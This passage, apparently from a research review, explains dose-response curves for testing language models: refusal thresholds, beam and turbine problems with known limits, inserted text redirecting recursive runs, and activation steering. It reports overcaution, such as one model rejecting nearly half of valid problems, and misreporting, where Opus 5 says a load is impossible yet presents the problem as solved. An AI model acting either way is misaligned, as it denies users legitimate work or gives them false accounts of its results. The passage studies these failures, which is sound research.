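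A model may also be biased toward the word "no" itself. To test for this, Dong and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake. A bias toward "no" raises the threshold in the original question and lowers it by the same amount in the reversed one. If the thresholds are +4 and −3, for example, their average, 0.5, is the underlying threshold, and half their difference, 3.5, is the bias toward "no". Four of the 16 models tested had a strong bias toward "no" and an underlying threshold near zero. The other 12 were still biased against acting after the correction.

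These thresholds did not carry over well to other tasks. Across 18 models, their correlation with the equivalent measure for the software-tool test was −0.01, so a threshold fitted on one task does not measure how cautious a model is in general.

### A curve with a known correct answer

In some engineering problems, the correct curve is a step at an exact place. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, asked 12 models about steel beams under load and spinning turbine disks. They calculated the load at which each beam collapses and the speed at which each disk bursts, then set the stated load or speed slightly or far above or below that limit. The position on the path is

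margin = stated value / limit − 1

A model should solve every problem with a negative margin and refuse every one with a positive margin, because a positive margin means the beam or disk could not survive. Margins ranged from 0.01% to 30% in both directions. The table shows some results from the main set.

| | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Valid problems wrongly rejected |
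|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 18 of 38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 38 |

GPT-6-Luna would look good if it were tested only on impossible beams, but it also rejected almost half of the valid problems. Tests on both sides of the limit are necessary to distinguish a model whose curve has the correct step from one that refuses too much.

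On a finer grid of beams, Fable 5.1 rejected none of six designs that were 0.03% over the limit and all six that were 0.1% over. With so few designs per point, the exact shape of the step is uncertain. Ignoring an excess of 0.03% may be sensible, because the stated loads could be rounded. Yang and Wang found that rounding could make the beams with small margins possible, but not those at 10% or more.

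Opus 5 accepted beams that were 10% and 30% beyond collapse, so rounding can't explain its failures. Poor arithmetic can't explain them either, because no model's median error was above 0.014% when Yang and Wang asked only for the limit. Some of Opus 5's replies stated that the load was too high, then gave the requested numbers and marked the problem as solved.

Whether Opus 5 rejected impossible designs depended on the form of the question. When asked for a full answer, it accepted 21 of a new set of 40 impossible designs, even though it was told to decline if any quantity had no valid value. When asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 and made no mistakes on the valid designs. The model therefore has two curves for the same physical quantity, only one of which has a step, in almost exactly the right place.

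### Changing the amount of text

The horizontal axis can also be the length of a passage. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) repeatedly fed GPT-4o-mini its own output and inserted 5 to 400 tokens (words or parts of words) of new text partway through. Kaplanski then checked whether the run ended on a different kind of text from a matching run without the insertion. About 40 tokens were enough to change the ending in half the runs, and the rate levelled off near 67%.

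Even without an insertion, two runs ended differently about 35% of the time, so the inserted text accounts for at most about 32 percentage points. A curve without this baseline would make the model look much easier to redirect than it is.

Kaplanski also found a dip with longer insertions in a version that kept the whole history. The share of runs that moved to a new kind of text and stayed there was 51% with 1,500 inserted tokens, 32% with 2,000 and 41% with 3,000. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the dip shrank by 73% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The dip came mostly from the timing of the measurement and the definition of staying there.

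### Changing the model instead of the input

Diagnostic curves in the sense used so far vary the input and don't require access to a model's internal values. Researchers who have that access can draw a different kind of curve by keeping the prompt fixed and changing those values. In activation steering, they add a vector *v* to the values at one layer, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, and plot the output against the strength *α*. The vector usually represents the difference between two kinds of text, such as safe and harmful replies. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the probability of most words rises to a single peak and then falls as *α* increases, and reports the same pattern in eleven language models. This happens because words compete for probability. Suppose three words have starting scores of 0, 2 and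 4, and steering raises those scores by 3, 2 and 0 per unit of *α*. The second word at first gains probability from the third, then loses it to the first, so its probability is 0.12, 0.42, 0.47, 0.27 and 0.12 as *α* goes from 0 to 4 in steps of 1.

Steering can also change an agent's behaviour unevenly. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) used a vector meant to make a Qwen model more eager to use tools. The model used no tools in 38% of tasks without steering, 58% at a strength of 2 and 26% at a strength of 3. Each figure comes from 50 tasks, so the rise from 38% to 58% is only about twice its standard error.

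A curve over steering strength can't stand in for one over the prompt, even if both aim to change the same thing. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) compares two attempts to make simulated people feel gratitude or a lack of control, one by having the model write about such an event and the other by adding a vector. For gratitude, a strength of about 2.7 matched the writing task's effect on the main questionnaire. For lack of control, even the weakest strength tested, 1.8, had a larger effect than the writing task. It also raised reported fatigue well above the level the writing task produced.
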